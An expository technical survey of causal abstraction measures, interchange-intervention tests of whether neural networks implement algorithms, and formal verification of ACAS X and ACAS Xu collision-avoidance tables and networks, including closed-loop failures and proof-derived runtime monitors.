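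| Models compared | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Rischel and Weichwald's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Full model and first simplification | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| First and second simplifications | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full model and second simplification | 1.52 | 0.37 |

The two small divergences add up to 0.61, but the overall divergence is 1.52. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each reading, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Readings above 1 have a probability of 39 per cent in the full model, 17 per cent in the first simplification and about 1 per cent in the second. (The last two figures follow from the example's formulas, though the paper prints 0.01 per cent for the last.) The second simplification therefore makes these readings far too rare, and this error has a weight of 39 per cent in the comparison with the full model but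 only 17 per cent in the comparison with the first simplification. Rischel and Weichwald also show that the overall divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the divergences of both steps are arbitrarily small.

Their own measure guarantees that

total error ≤ e₁ + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors of the two steps. This needs two properties. Going through an intermediate model must never give a shorter distance than going directly, and abstracting two distributions in the same way must never move them further apart. The first step's error then can't grow when the second map acts on it, so k is at most 1. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves the same bound for four measures built on a symmetric alternative to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

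### When fine states with one coarse value behave differently

The exact definitions exclude total cholesterol. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, point out that researchers often can't avoid such variables, because compressing images or other large datasets nearly always groups together things with different effects. They propose *projected abstractions*, which treat a coarse intervention as a random choice among the fine interventions that fit it. Each fine intervention is chosen with the probability that its values would occur naturally, given their causes.

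In their example, two insurance companies sell two cheap plans and an expensive one. The first cheap plan pays 90 per cent of claims and the second pays 10 per cent. Among customers with cheap plans, four in five at company 1 have the good plan, compared with one in five at company 2. Giving a customer of company 1 a cheap plan therefore leads to payment with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

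For company 2, the figure is 0.26. In the fine model, the company makes no difference once the plan is known, but in the coarse model it does, because it is evidence about which cheap plan the customer has. The coarse diagram therefore needs an extra arrow from company to payment, and without it a valid calculation can give a wrong answer.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way agrees with the fine model on every question that the coarse variables can express, including what would have happened under different circumstances. This agreement depends on how they define a coarse intervention. In Spirtes and Scheines's model, a projected abstraction would give a 61 per cent chance of heart disease after setting total cholesterol to medium. That figure is right for a treatment that produces the two kinds of medium total in their natural proportions, but wrong for any drug that consistently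 produces one of them.

An abstraction can also fail when outside conditions change, for example when researchers develop it on one population and use it on another. An exact transformation has to hold for only one distribution of the outside influences, while a uniform transformation has to hold for all of them. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) instead consider every distribution within a chosen distance of the observed one. Their method looks for the abstraction map whose error is smallest under the worst of these distributions. They derive bounds to guide the choice of distance, and in their experiments the method did better than earlier ones when conditions shifted. However, it averages the error over interventions, so a rare intervention with a large error may have little effect on the result.

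### Accounts from category theory

Some researchers use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine, to relate the several definitions of causal abstraction. They define an abstraction as a *natural transformation*, a family of maps between two models that meets the commuting condition for every process. Englberger and Dhami prove that, for a standard kind of probabilistic causal model, their version of this definition is equivalent to requiring the two models to agree on the result of every intervention.

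Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that one general definition of abstraction covers most of the earlier ones. They also find a stronger kind of abstraction, in which each coarse mechanism matches a particular arrangement of fine mechanisms. Ordinary constructive abstraction only requires the two models to give the same results for interventions. They work out when a constructive abstraction has the stronger property, but leave open how often typical examples have it. According to them, Englberger and Dhami's definition describes this stronger kind once it is corrected.

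### Runs and interventions

Abstract interpretation and causal abstraction both compare two routes from a fine state to a coarse result, but they require agreement over different things.

| Method | Over interventions | Over inputs or outside conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation | not considered | worst case |
| Approximate abstraction, basic version | worst case | worst case |
| Approximate abstraction, probabilistic version | worst case | average |
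| Felekis and colleagues' robust abstraction | average | worst distribution near the observed one |

Abstract interpretation covers every run that the program's own instructions can produce. In the loop that writes to a 100-cell array, the analysis proved that x is between 1 and 99 at every write. If a hardware fault sets x to 150 just before a write, the program writes outside the array. The proof is still valid because the fault is an intervention, do(x = 150), that no run of the program reproduces. A causal abstraction would cover this case only if the modeller had included it among the allowed interventions. A result may not hold outside that list, just as Astrée's results may not hold outside the input ranges that Airbus engineers declared.

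The two methods also differ in how they handle fine states that share a coarse state but lead to different outcomes. Abstract interpretation only requires the coarse answer to contain every possible outcome. Exact causal abstraction requires equality, which few maps satisfy. When a map does satisfy it, coarse claims about what can happen and how likely it is also hold for the fine model, as do claims about what never happens. As the diet example shows, an average error supports none of these claims about an individual patient.

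A causal model can return ranges, as Spirtes and Scheines suggest, and a doctor who has to avoid harming any patient would need them. The ranges still depend on the fine model being right about interventions. LDL is itself a coarse variable that covers particles of different sizes, so "set LDL to 150" could be ambiguous too. Even a directly measured variable can have this problem. Rischel and Weichwald point out that someone could set a thermometer's reading by holding a lighter next to it or by taping down the needle, and only the lighter warms the air. Researchers can look for such ambiguity by running trials of several treatments that change the variable by the same amount. If similar patients have different outcomes under different treatments, the variable leaves out something that matters. Matching outcomes are evidence only about the treatments tested.

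## A neural network explained as an algorithm

Researchers can look for ambiguous interventions far more thoroughly in a neural network than in a patient, because they can read and change every number inside it. Many use this access to look for an algorithm that the network *implements*. The network is the fine level and the algorithm is the coarse level. Under causal abstraction, changing a step of the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the part of the network that carries out that step. Proving something about a short algorithm is much easier than proving it about millions of weights, but the proof is useful only if the network follows the algorithm.

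### Copying part of one run into another

Suppose a network is given two pairs of symbols and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the symbols match in both pairs or differ in both. It should answer "yes" to AA BB and to AB CD, but "no" to AA BC. Psychologists use this task to test abstract thinking in children and chimpanzees. An obvious algorithm checks whether the symbols in each pair match, then compares the two answers.

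Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network for this task. In a slightly simplified version, each of the four inputs is 0 or 1, and the first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The sum h₁ + h₂ is the difference p between the first two inputs, and h₃ + h₄ is the difference q between the last two. The later layers compute

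y = |p − q| − 0.99(p + q),

and the network answers "yes" if y is zero or less.

An *interchange intervention* tests whether h₁ and h₂ together carry the answer to the algorithm's first check. A researcher runs the network on a "source" input and records h₁ and h₂, then runs it on a "base" input, replaces h₁ and h₂ with the recorded values, and lets the run finish. The predicted result is the algorithm's output for the source's first pair combined with the base's second pair.

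| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source: 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1.98 | yes |

Both original runs end in "no". The mixed run combines two pairs that differ, so the algorithm predicts "yes", which is what the network outputs. Copying only h₁ would have left the answer at "no", so h₁ alone doesn't encode the result of the first check.

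*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such trials, over many bases and sources, in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. For this network it is 100 per cent, which we can prove without running any trials because p and q can only be 0 or 1 and the formula for y is right in all four cases.

### When the map does the work

Trained networks seldom give a variable its own neurons. They usually spread it over many neurons that also carry other information, so researchers translate the network's state before they intervene. An *alignment map* φ is an invertible function that turns the values in a layer into the same number of new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between runs and translates back:

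new state = φ⁻¹(φ(base state), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(source state)).

The simplest φ leaves the neurons as they are. A linear φ rotates the space of possible states, and a non-linear φ can be an invertible neural network. Researchers usually train φ to maximize the accuracy. Geiger and colleagues report that in one network trained on the pairs task, no set of neurons matched the algorithm's steps, but the steps could be found after a rotation.

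A map can also do part of the algorithm's work itself. In another of their examples, a circuit computes the final answer d₂ directly from all four inputs. It also computes d₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if not, but never uses it. No part of the circuit checks the second pair separately. Now define new coordinates:

b₁ = d₁, and b₂ = 1 if d₁ = d₂, otherwise 0.

b₂ always shows whether the second pair matches. Suppose both pairs match in the base, so every value is 1, and the source supplies b₁ = 0. Translating back gives d₁ = 0, and since b₂ = 1 requires d₁ and d₂ to be equal, d₂ = 0 as well. The circuit outputs "no", as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, because the map performs the comparison in the algorithm's last step. Changing d₁ in the circuit itself has no effect on the output.

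### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a map can do this for almost any network. Given a network and any algorithm for the same task, some alignment map gives perfect agreement under every interchange intervention, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can;
- no layer gives two different inputs the same state;
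- for every layer and every possible output, some state of the layer leads to that output;
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network does the task correctly.

The proof requires far more possible states than inputs. It constructs φ so that each new coordinate identifies the layer's whole state, which is enough to work out any step of the algorithm. Swapping coordinates between runs then produces combinations that never occur in an ordinary run. Because φ⁻¹ can be chosen freely for these combinations, the proof maps each one to an unused state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. In effect, φ⁻¹ contains a table of the algorithm's answers. Like the exact-arithmetic robustness certificates, the theorem assumes numbers with unlimited digits. In practice this makes little difference, since even 16 neurons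 with 32-bit values have 2⁵¹² possible states.

The theorem doesn't show that anyone can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. In one task, a language model reads a sentence that introduces two people and then says that one of them gave something away, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. They tested Pythia, a family of research language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. At every size, non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights. Those models could not do the task, and the two smallest sizes never learned it even with full training. The theorem assumes a network that does the task, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

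For the largest model, linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance did. That suggests linear maps are a better guide to what the model does, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally.

Another experiment used a small network trained on the pairs task. With linear maps, accuracy for the three-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to indicate where the network stored its two intermediate answers. Accuracy did not fall there with non-linear maps. For another algorithm, which copies the first symbol and does everything else in its last step, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, no better than guessing. This probably reflects the limits of the maps more than the network itself, since a non-linear map could fit the algorithm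 almost perfectly to 1,000 training examples but not to 1.28 million.

Sutter and colleagues call the problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss information that the network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can match the network to any algorithm. There is no principled way to decide how much to restrict the maps between these extremes.

### Simpler maps and new cases

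Many researchers allow only linear maps. When Geiger and colleagues wrote, they knew of no large pretrained language model that stored such a variable non-linearly, although some small networks do. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are less flexible and failed to find meaningful variables in harder tasks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that exact agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is.

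Geiger and colleagues prefer to require more of the explanation. They accept that, if the maps are unrestricted, every sufficiently large network that does a task implements every algorithm for it in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm predicts. But people usually want an explanation to predict what will happen in new cases. If a child who learned the pairs task with shapes and faces really uses the three steps, the child should also be able to do it with arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

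Sutter and colleagues' results give this proposal some support. Their maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low on sentences with names absent from the maps' training data. Testing on more examples of the same kind would therefore not have exposed the problem. Testing on different kinds of examples is stricter, but it still provides evidence only about the kinds tested.

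### Ten systems with known explanations

Nobody knows the full explanation of a large language model, so it is hard to tell whether a test distinguishes true explanations from false ones. For *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues therefore assembled ten simulated systems with known explanations. They include a gas of 128 particles, a population of predators and prey, and the 6502, a processor used in early home computers, which they simulated at the level of transistors, logic gates and instructions. One system is a neural network compiled from a short sorting program. For each system they also made broken versions, such as a 6502 with one bit of a register stuck at 0, and tried over thirty measures of how well an explanation fits.

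Only some measures based on interventions reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones. Measures that compare outputs in ordinary runs, or the information each level contains, did not.

Six smaller tests show why. In one of them, the explanation is that an input sets M and M sets the output Y. It leaves out two switches, a and b. In the broken version, the system actually computes

Y = 1 if M = 1 or a ≠ b, otherwise Y = 0.

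The switches a and b are equal in ordinary runs, so Y equals M, even when an experimenter changes M alone. If the experimenter also sets a and b at random, they differ half the time, and when they differ, Y is wrong whenever M is 0. Leaving a part out of an explanation assumes that it has no effect, and intervening on that part tests the assumption. Thompson's evolved circuit would have failed such a test, because some cells affected the output without being connected to it.

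Interchange-intervention accuracy detected only two of the six faults. It missed the switches and an incorrect formula for m. In that second case, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Copying m from a run with x = 5 gives z = 13 in both, although m is 10 in the system and 15 in the explanation. This error doesn't matter to someone who needs only z, but it would mislead anyone who used m to monitor the system.

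Méloux and colleagues propose the *Causal Abstraction Error*, or CAE. It applies randomly chosen interventions to the system and the explanation and takes the average distance D between the results:

CAE = average of D(result in the explanation, α(result in the system)).

The CAE sets variables to chosen values instead of copying them between runs. Setting m to 10 gives z = 13 in the system but about 9.7 in the explanation, which shows that the explanation's formula is wrong. The interventions also include random changes to the parts that the explanation leaves out. The CAE detected all six faults with these random changes, but missed two without them. Méloux and colleagues prove that, if the interventions at each level match up and D is a suitable distance, the total error of successive abstractions is no greater than the sum of their individual errors.

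The evidence for the CAE on neural networks is still thin. Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, and a compiler, not training, set its weights. Most of the systems have no left-out parts, so the case for intervening on such parts rests mainly on the two small tests. Those interventions can also push a system into states it never otherwise reaches, and in another of the six tests this raised the score of the correct explanation. The CAE also takes the abstraction map as given, so a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

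### Errors that occur once in a million cases

Thirty random interventions were enough to expose most of the broken explanations, but most of those explanations were wrong often. To study rarer errors, Méloux and colleagues compiled sorting networks for increasingly long sequences and paired them with an explanation that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. This happens with probability 1/ℓ in a random sequence of length ℓ. The number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to ℓ because the error became rarer, not because the network became larger.

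If an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of cases, the chance that n random interventions all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bringing this below 5 per cent takes about 3/p interventions, or about three million if p is one in a million.

| Random interventions | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.003 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 63 per cent |
| 3,000,000 | 95 per cent |

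The small network for the pairs task contains a rare error of this kind. Its explanation is exact when every input is 0 or 1. If the inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, y is positive whenever one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's, so the network outputs "no" for the inputs 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.504, although the numbers in each pair differ. The error occurs in about one in 150 cases with four random inputs, and thirty random interventions would miss it 82 per cent of the time.

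Such errors barely change an average score, even when sampling finds them. Suppose an explanation is exactly right except in one case in a million, where it has an error of 1, the maximum. Its worst-case error is 1, but its CAE is 0.000001, and Méloux and colleagues treat scores of up to 0.10 as consistent with a valid explanation. A service that answers 100 million questions a day would meet the failing case about 100 times a day, and more often if someone searched for it. Three million trials without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that failures occur at most once in a million cases, as long as future cases come from the same distribution. No number of random trials can show that the rate is zero. That requires a method that covers every case at once, such as interval analysis.

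### From an explanation to a safety proof

For a safety property that concerns only the network's outputs, the alignment map hardly matters. It is enough to prove that the network's output is within some distance e of the algorithm's on every permitted input, and that the algorithm meets the specification with a margin larger than e. An explanation can make the proof easier by dividing it into cases, as it does for the pairs network with inputs of 0 and 1. For a trained network, a verifier would have to bound the difference over all inputs at once, in the arithmetic the network uses. That is at least as hard as proving robustness, and the networks people most want to explain are much larger than current verifiers can handle.

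Engineers need more if they rely on what happens inside the network, for example if a monitor shuts the system down when one variable takes a dangerous value. They would have to fix the alignment map before testing it and keep it too simple to compute the algorithm's answers itself. They would also need a worst-case bound over every intervention the proof relies on, including the effect of every part the explanation leaves out.

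If that effect isn't zero, the coarse model can allow for it by returning a set of possible values, as the repaired model of the tank did. In the example with the two switches, a sound explanation would say that Y is 1 when M is 1, and may be 0 or 1 when M is 0. Engineers could still prove that M = 1 always produces Y = 1, but not that M = 0 keeps Y at 0. The proof would apply to only one set of weights, so they would have to check it again after further training.

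## Aircraft collision avoidance from advisory to flight path

A proof about a network's outputs may not show whether the system it controls is safe, because each output affects the network's next input. Researchers proved many properties of a set of neural networks that choose which way a drone should turn. Others later found that those networks could still steer a drone into a collision.

### A table of advisories

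Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration set out to replace it with a family of systems called ACAS X. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes two of them: ACAS Xa, which gives vertical advisories to pilots, and ACAS Xu, which adds horizontal advisories for drones. Both are meant to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

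ACAS X estimates the position and motion of both aircraft from sensors and data sent between them. It then looks up the situation in a table that scores each possible advisory, and issues the one with the best score. The designers computed the table from a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for each action. A near collision carries a large penalty, and an advisory carries a small one because needless advisories disrupt pilots. The table is therefore the best one for that model and those penalties, but this doesn't guarantee that every entry is safe.

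### Safe regions for an advisory

An aircraft's height changes continuously, but its advisory changes at most once a second. A system that mixes continuous motion with discrete decisions is called a *hybrid system*. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) modelled an ACAS Xa encounter as a hybrid system and proved when an advisory is safe.

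In the model, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the pilot's own aircraft keeps a constant horizontal velocity. The pilot may take a few seconds to react to an advisory, and may accelerate the wrong way in the meantime. After that, the pilot accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at no less than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, g.

Suppose the intruder is flying level, at horizontal distance r and height h relative to the pilot's aircraft, and the two are closing head-on at speed v. An advisory to climb is safe if, at every later time t,

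|r − vt| > 500 or h < low(t) − 100,

where low(t) is the lowest height the pilot's aircraft could have reached by then. The condition requires the aircraft to be far enough apart horizontally, or the pilot's aircraft to be far enough above the intruder.

For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing at 1,000 ft per second, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute. A pilot who reacts at once gains 100 ft in about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is more than about 6,050 ft away. If the pilot may take 3 seconds to react and may accelerate downwards at g/3 during that time, gaining 100 ft takes about 17 seconds, and the intruder must be more than about 17,600 ft away.

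The theorem has the form

safe start → [(advise; fly)*] no near collision.

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that the conclusion holds for every possible run. At each "advise" step, the controller may choose any advisory whose safe region contains the current situation. At each "fly" step, the pilot may choose any acceleration that complies with the advisory. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked the proof, which covers every instant of the flight.

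The model over-approximates the pilot's behaviour but not the intruder's, since it excludes turns and changes in vertical speed that a real intruder can make. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out that such severe restrictions on the intruder limit what earlier analyses could guarantee in practice.

### Where the table disagreed with the proof

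*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) compared the safe regions with a development version of the table, which has 648.6 billion grid points. It counted a disagreement when the table's advisory was outside its safe region and another advisory would have been safe. The disagreement rate was 2.4 per cent of the points if the pilot reacted at once and 2.3 per cent with a 3-second delay. The 2016 paper gives similar counts but restricts this check to about 196 billion points, which would make the share nearly 8 per cent.

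In one disagreement, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 33 ft per second. The intruder is 600 ft higher and descending at 25 ft per second, and they will pass in 20 seconds. If neither aircraft changes its vertical speed, the pilot's aircraft will be 560 ft above the intruder when they pass. The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys gains only about 68 ft while levelling off, and the intruder descends to within about 32 ft of the pilot's aircraft. The ACAS X team had also found this problem in simulations and was correcting it.

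Many disagreements are less serious, because the safe regions assume that the pilot follows the same advisory forever, but ACAS X can change it. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a weaker condition, under which a later advisory can still prevent a near collision. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, between 32 million and 899 million points (at most 0.14 per cent of the table) failed this condition when a better advisory was available.

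The comparison covered only the grid points, but ACAS X interpolates the scores between them. Suppose advisories A, B and C score 10, 0 and 6 at one point and 0, 10 and 6 at the next. A is best at the first point and B at the second, but halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 6, so ACAS X issues C, which a check of the advisories issued at the two points would not have tested.

### What Reluplex proved about the networks

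The table for ACAS Xu took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers replaced it with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network according to the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons and scores five options: a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) to the left or right, a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which requires no action.

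*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a tool for proving properties of such networks. Each neuron either passes on its total or outputs zero, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The tool leaves these choices open at first, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after repeatedly failing to satisfy both the neuron and the network's other equations. It often had to split only about a tenth of the neurons.

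| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores well enough | proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never chooses "clear of conflict" (two versions) | each proved for 42 networks |
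| Four properties about consistent advice in particular regions | each proved for 1 network |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never orders a strong turn | unfinished for the 1 network tested |
| With a large vertical separation, after a weak left turn the network orders another or "clear of conflict" | false for the 1 network tested |

The researchers decided that the 35 failures were acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour repeating the previous advisory. The failure in the last row was a genuine disagreement with the original table, which they planned to fix by retraining. (Reluplex also computed in floating point, without a guarantee that rounding errors could not affect its answers.)

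The completed proofs of the first property took about four and a half days of computing. Such checks have since become a standard benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 186 of them, each with a time limit of 116 seconds.

### Collisions in the complete system

A *closed-loop* analysis tracks the aircraft as well as the network, so each advisory affects the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 networks would prevent near collisions. They simplified the task by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that follows advisories immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

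They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, then worked backwards one second at a time from every possible near collision. Whenever they reached a valid starting state, they replayed the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. They usually found a real failure within a minute. In one case the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into danger.

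Ordinary simulation would have found such failures much less reliably. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters and found about 17 failures per batch when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only about one failure in every 14 batches when the aircraft converged from different altitudes. The networks came from an early prototype, so these failures do not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

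### Why the component proofs did not add up

One property that Reluplex proved is that the networks order a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, but it doesn't specify the direction. If the network used after a left turn always orders a right turn, and the network used after a right turn always orders a left, each network has the property, but together they make the drone weave.

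Suppose the drone flies at 500 ft per second towards an intruder 20 seconds away, alternating between strong left and strong right turns every second. It moves only about 260 ft sideways before they meet, which is a near collision. A steady strong left turn would have moved it about 4,800 ft. The component proofs don't distinguish between these two flights, because each proof concerns a single output and the flights differ in their sequence of outputs.

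The effect of a turn also depends on the aircraft's speed, which a property of the network alone does not capture. A strong turn held for ten seconds moves a drone sideways by about 2,560 ft at 1,000 ft per second, but only about 256 ft at 100 ft per second. Many of the failures Bak and Tran found involved a slow drone and a fast intruder.

The numerical encoding of bearing in the networks' inputs caused another problem. Bearings of 179.9 and −179.9 degrees point in almost the same direction, but the numbers are far apart. In one failure, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right as the bearing crossed this jump, a few seconds before the near collision. A proof of robustness to small numerical changes in either bearing would not have compared the two.

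To prove the whole system safe from component properties, we need a set S of situations such that:

- every encounter starts in S;
- S contains no near collisions;
- from any situation in S, following the network's advisory keeps the aircraft in S until the next advisory.

The aircraft then never leave S, just as x never left its interval in the program loop. Reluplex's properties don't cover the third condition because they don't describe how the aircraft move.

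In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) derived properties that together guarantee safety for flights of any length. They started from a theorem by Jeannin and colleagues about a controller that may choose any advisory meeting the safety condition. A network that chooses only such advisories refines that controller, so the theorem's guarantee also applies to the network.

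Two of eight networks for vertical avoidance, each with 270 neurons, passed verification against intruders in level flight, though the proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advisories. The other six failed. In one failure, a near collision came six seconds after an order to reverse a climb. When the intruder could climb or descend, a partial search also found failures in the two networks that had passed.

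### What can happen between two checks

Bak and Tran proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second, using the version with rounded inputs, but they checked for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 ft per second close at 2,400 ft per second, so they can be 1,200 ft apart at one check, pass through the same point half a second later, and be 1,200 ft apart again at the next check.

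For straight flight at relative speed v, with checks every s seconds, staying at least 500 ft apart at every instant requires a distance D at each check of at least

D = √(500² + (vs/2)²).

The worst case is a closest approach exactly halfway between two checks.

| Time between checks | Distance closed between checks (ft) | Separation needed at each check (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2,400 | 1,300 |
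| 0.5 seconds | 1,200 | 781 |
| 0.1 seconds | 240 | 514 |

This gap affects the proof of safety but not the failures, because in each failure the aircraft were already too close at the instant of a check. Bak and Tran point out that the analysis could cover continuous time by enlarging the sets of states it follows.

Delayed data also reduces the margin. At a closing speed of 2,400 ft per second, a position reading a quarter of a second old can overstate the separation by 600 ft. A proof that the modelled aircraft stay 1,000 ft apart would therefore not ensure the real ones stay 500 ft apart. The proof would need a margin of at least 600 ft beyond the required distance, plus enough to cover the distance closed between checks.

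### Bounding the distance between two trajectories

An *approximate simulation relation* gives a margin that holds for a whole flight. It matches fine steps with coarse steps, as seL4's refinement proof does, but the paired states may be up to a distance δ apart. If the two systems start in paired states, their trajectories stay within δ of each other forever.

Suppose a coarse model follows a planned path exactly, while the real aircraft drifts off it in gusts. Each second the autopilot removes 20 per cent of the deviation, and a gust adds up to 40 ft. A deviation of at most δ becomes at most 0.8δ + 40, so it stays within δ if

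0.8δ + 40 ≤ δ, which means δ ≥ 200.

If the real aircraft stays within 200 ft of its planned path, a proof that the path stays 700 ft from an intruder guarantees that the real aircraft stays 500 ft away, as long as the intruder's modelled position is correct. If the intruder can also be 200 ft from its modelled position, the planned separation has to be 900 ft to guarantee the same 500 ft.

Discrete decisions make such relations harder to find. If the networks output a left turn on one side of a boundary and a right turn on the other, two drones that start a foot apart can end up thousands of feet apart. Bak and Tran's proof for rounded inputs therefore doesn't carry over to the original networks, whose unrounded inputs can fall on the other side of a boundary from the rounded ones. A coarse model could allow both turns near each boundary, but then both would have to be safe. Alternatively,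 engineers could build the rounding into the drone, so that the proof applies to the actual system.

### Monitors derived from a proof

The other way to connect the levels is to check during the flight whether the model still fits. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives this check from the model used in the proof. A monitor tests whether the model allows the system to go from one measurement to the next. The derivation also produces a proof that the model allows any step that passes the test.

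In Jeannin and colleagues' model, a pilot ordered to climb at 25 ft per second must, after the reaction time, gain at least about 8 ft per second of vertical speed each second until reaching it. The monitor's condition for an interval of s seconds is

new speed ≥ min(25, old speed + 8s).

If the aircraft gains only 5 ft per second in one second while below the target, it fails the test, and the theorem no longer guarantees a safe outcome even if the advisory was correct.

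A monitor can also check the controller's decisions. A drone could fly with an unverified network while the monitor replaces any advisory outside the safe region with one inside it, if one exists. Jeannin and colleagues suggested this for ACAS X, and some proposals for making general AI systems safe rely on similar monitors. The proof then depends on the monitor and the replacement advisories, so it doesn't require proving anything about the network.

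A monitor that watches physical motion can detect a departure from the model only after it begins. If an intruder aircraft turns unexpectedly, there may be no safe advisory left by the time the monitor reacts. The model therefore has to leave enough room to detect the departure and carry out a fallback manoeuvre. Sensor errors can also cause the monitor to miss a departure or report one that hasn't happened.

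The software that runs the monitor must also be correct. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, used three theorem provers to extend safety proofs from a hybrid model to the executable controller, and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs still assume that the physical surroundings fit the model, and verified monitors check this assumption as the robot runs.

### Controllers that see through a camera

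Recent closed-loop proofs cover systems with more complicated motion, but usually assume that the controller receives exact measurements. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that networks inspired by ACAS X are safe under limits on how the aircraft move, and found that looser limits could lead to unsafe encounters. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) follow possible states forwards from the starting states and backwards from unsafe ones, which makes proofs for nonlinear systems more practical. Their method covers a fixed number of time steps and controllers with the same simple kind of neuron as the ACAS Xu networks.

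When a system uses a camera, the proof also needs a model of which images can occur in each state. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a car that must brake before reaching a stationary obstacle. A perception network uses an image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another network uses that estimate and the car's speed to set the braking force 20 times a second. For the colour version, they trained a small network to generate the camera's view for any state and any lighting or other conditions within a chosen range. The verifier can then bound all the images this network could produce.

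They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Image model | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, from earlier work | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, newly trained | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Every cell in the greyscale result has either a proof or a counterexample. But the physical state has only two numbers, distance and speed, and the colour result uses a perception network with just 98,000 parameters. A larger network with 1.73 million parameters cut the average error in distance from 38 to 17 cm, but in about ten GPU-hours the method proved only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the smaller network.

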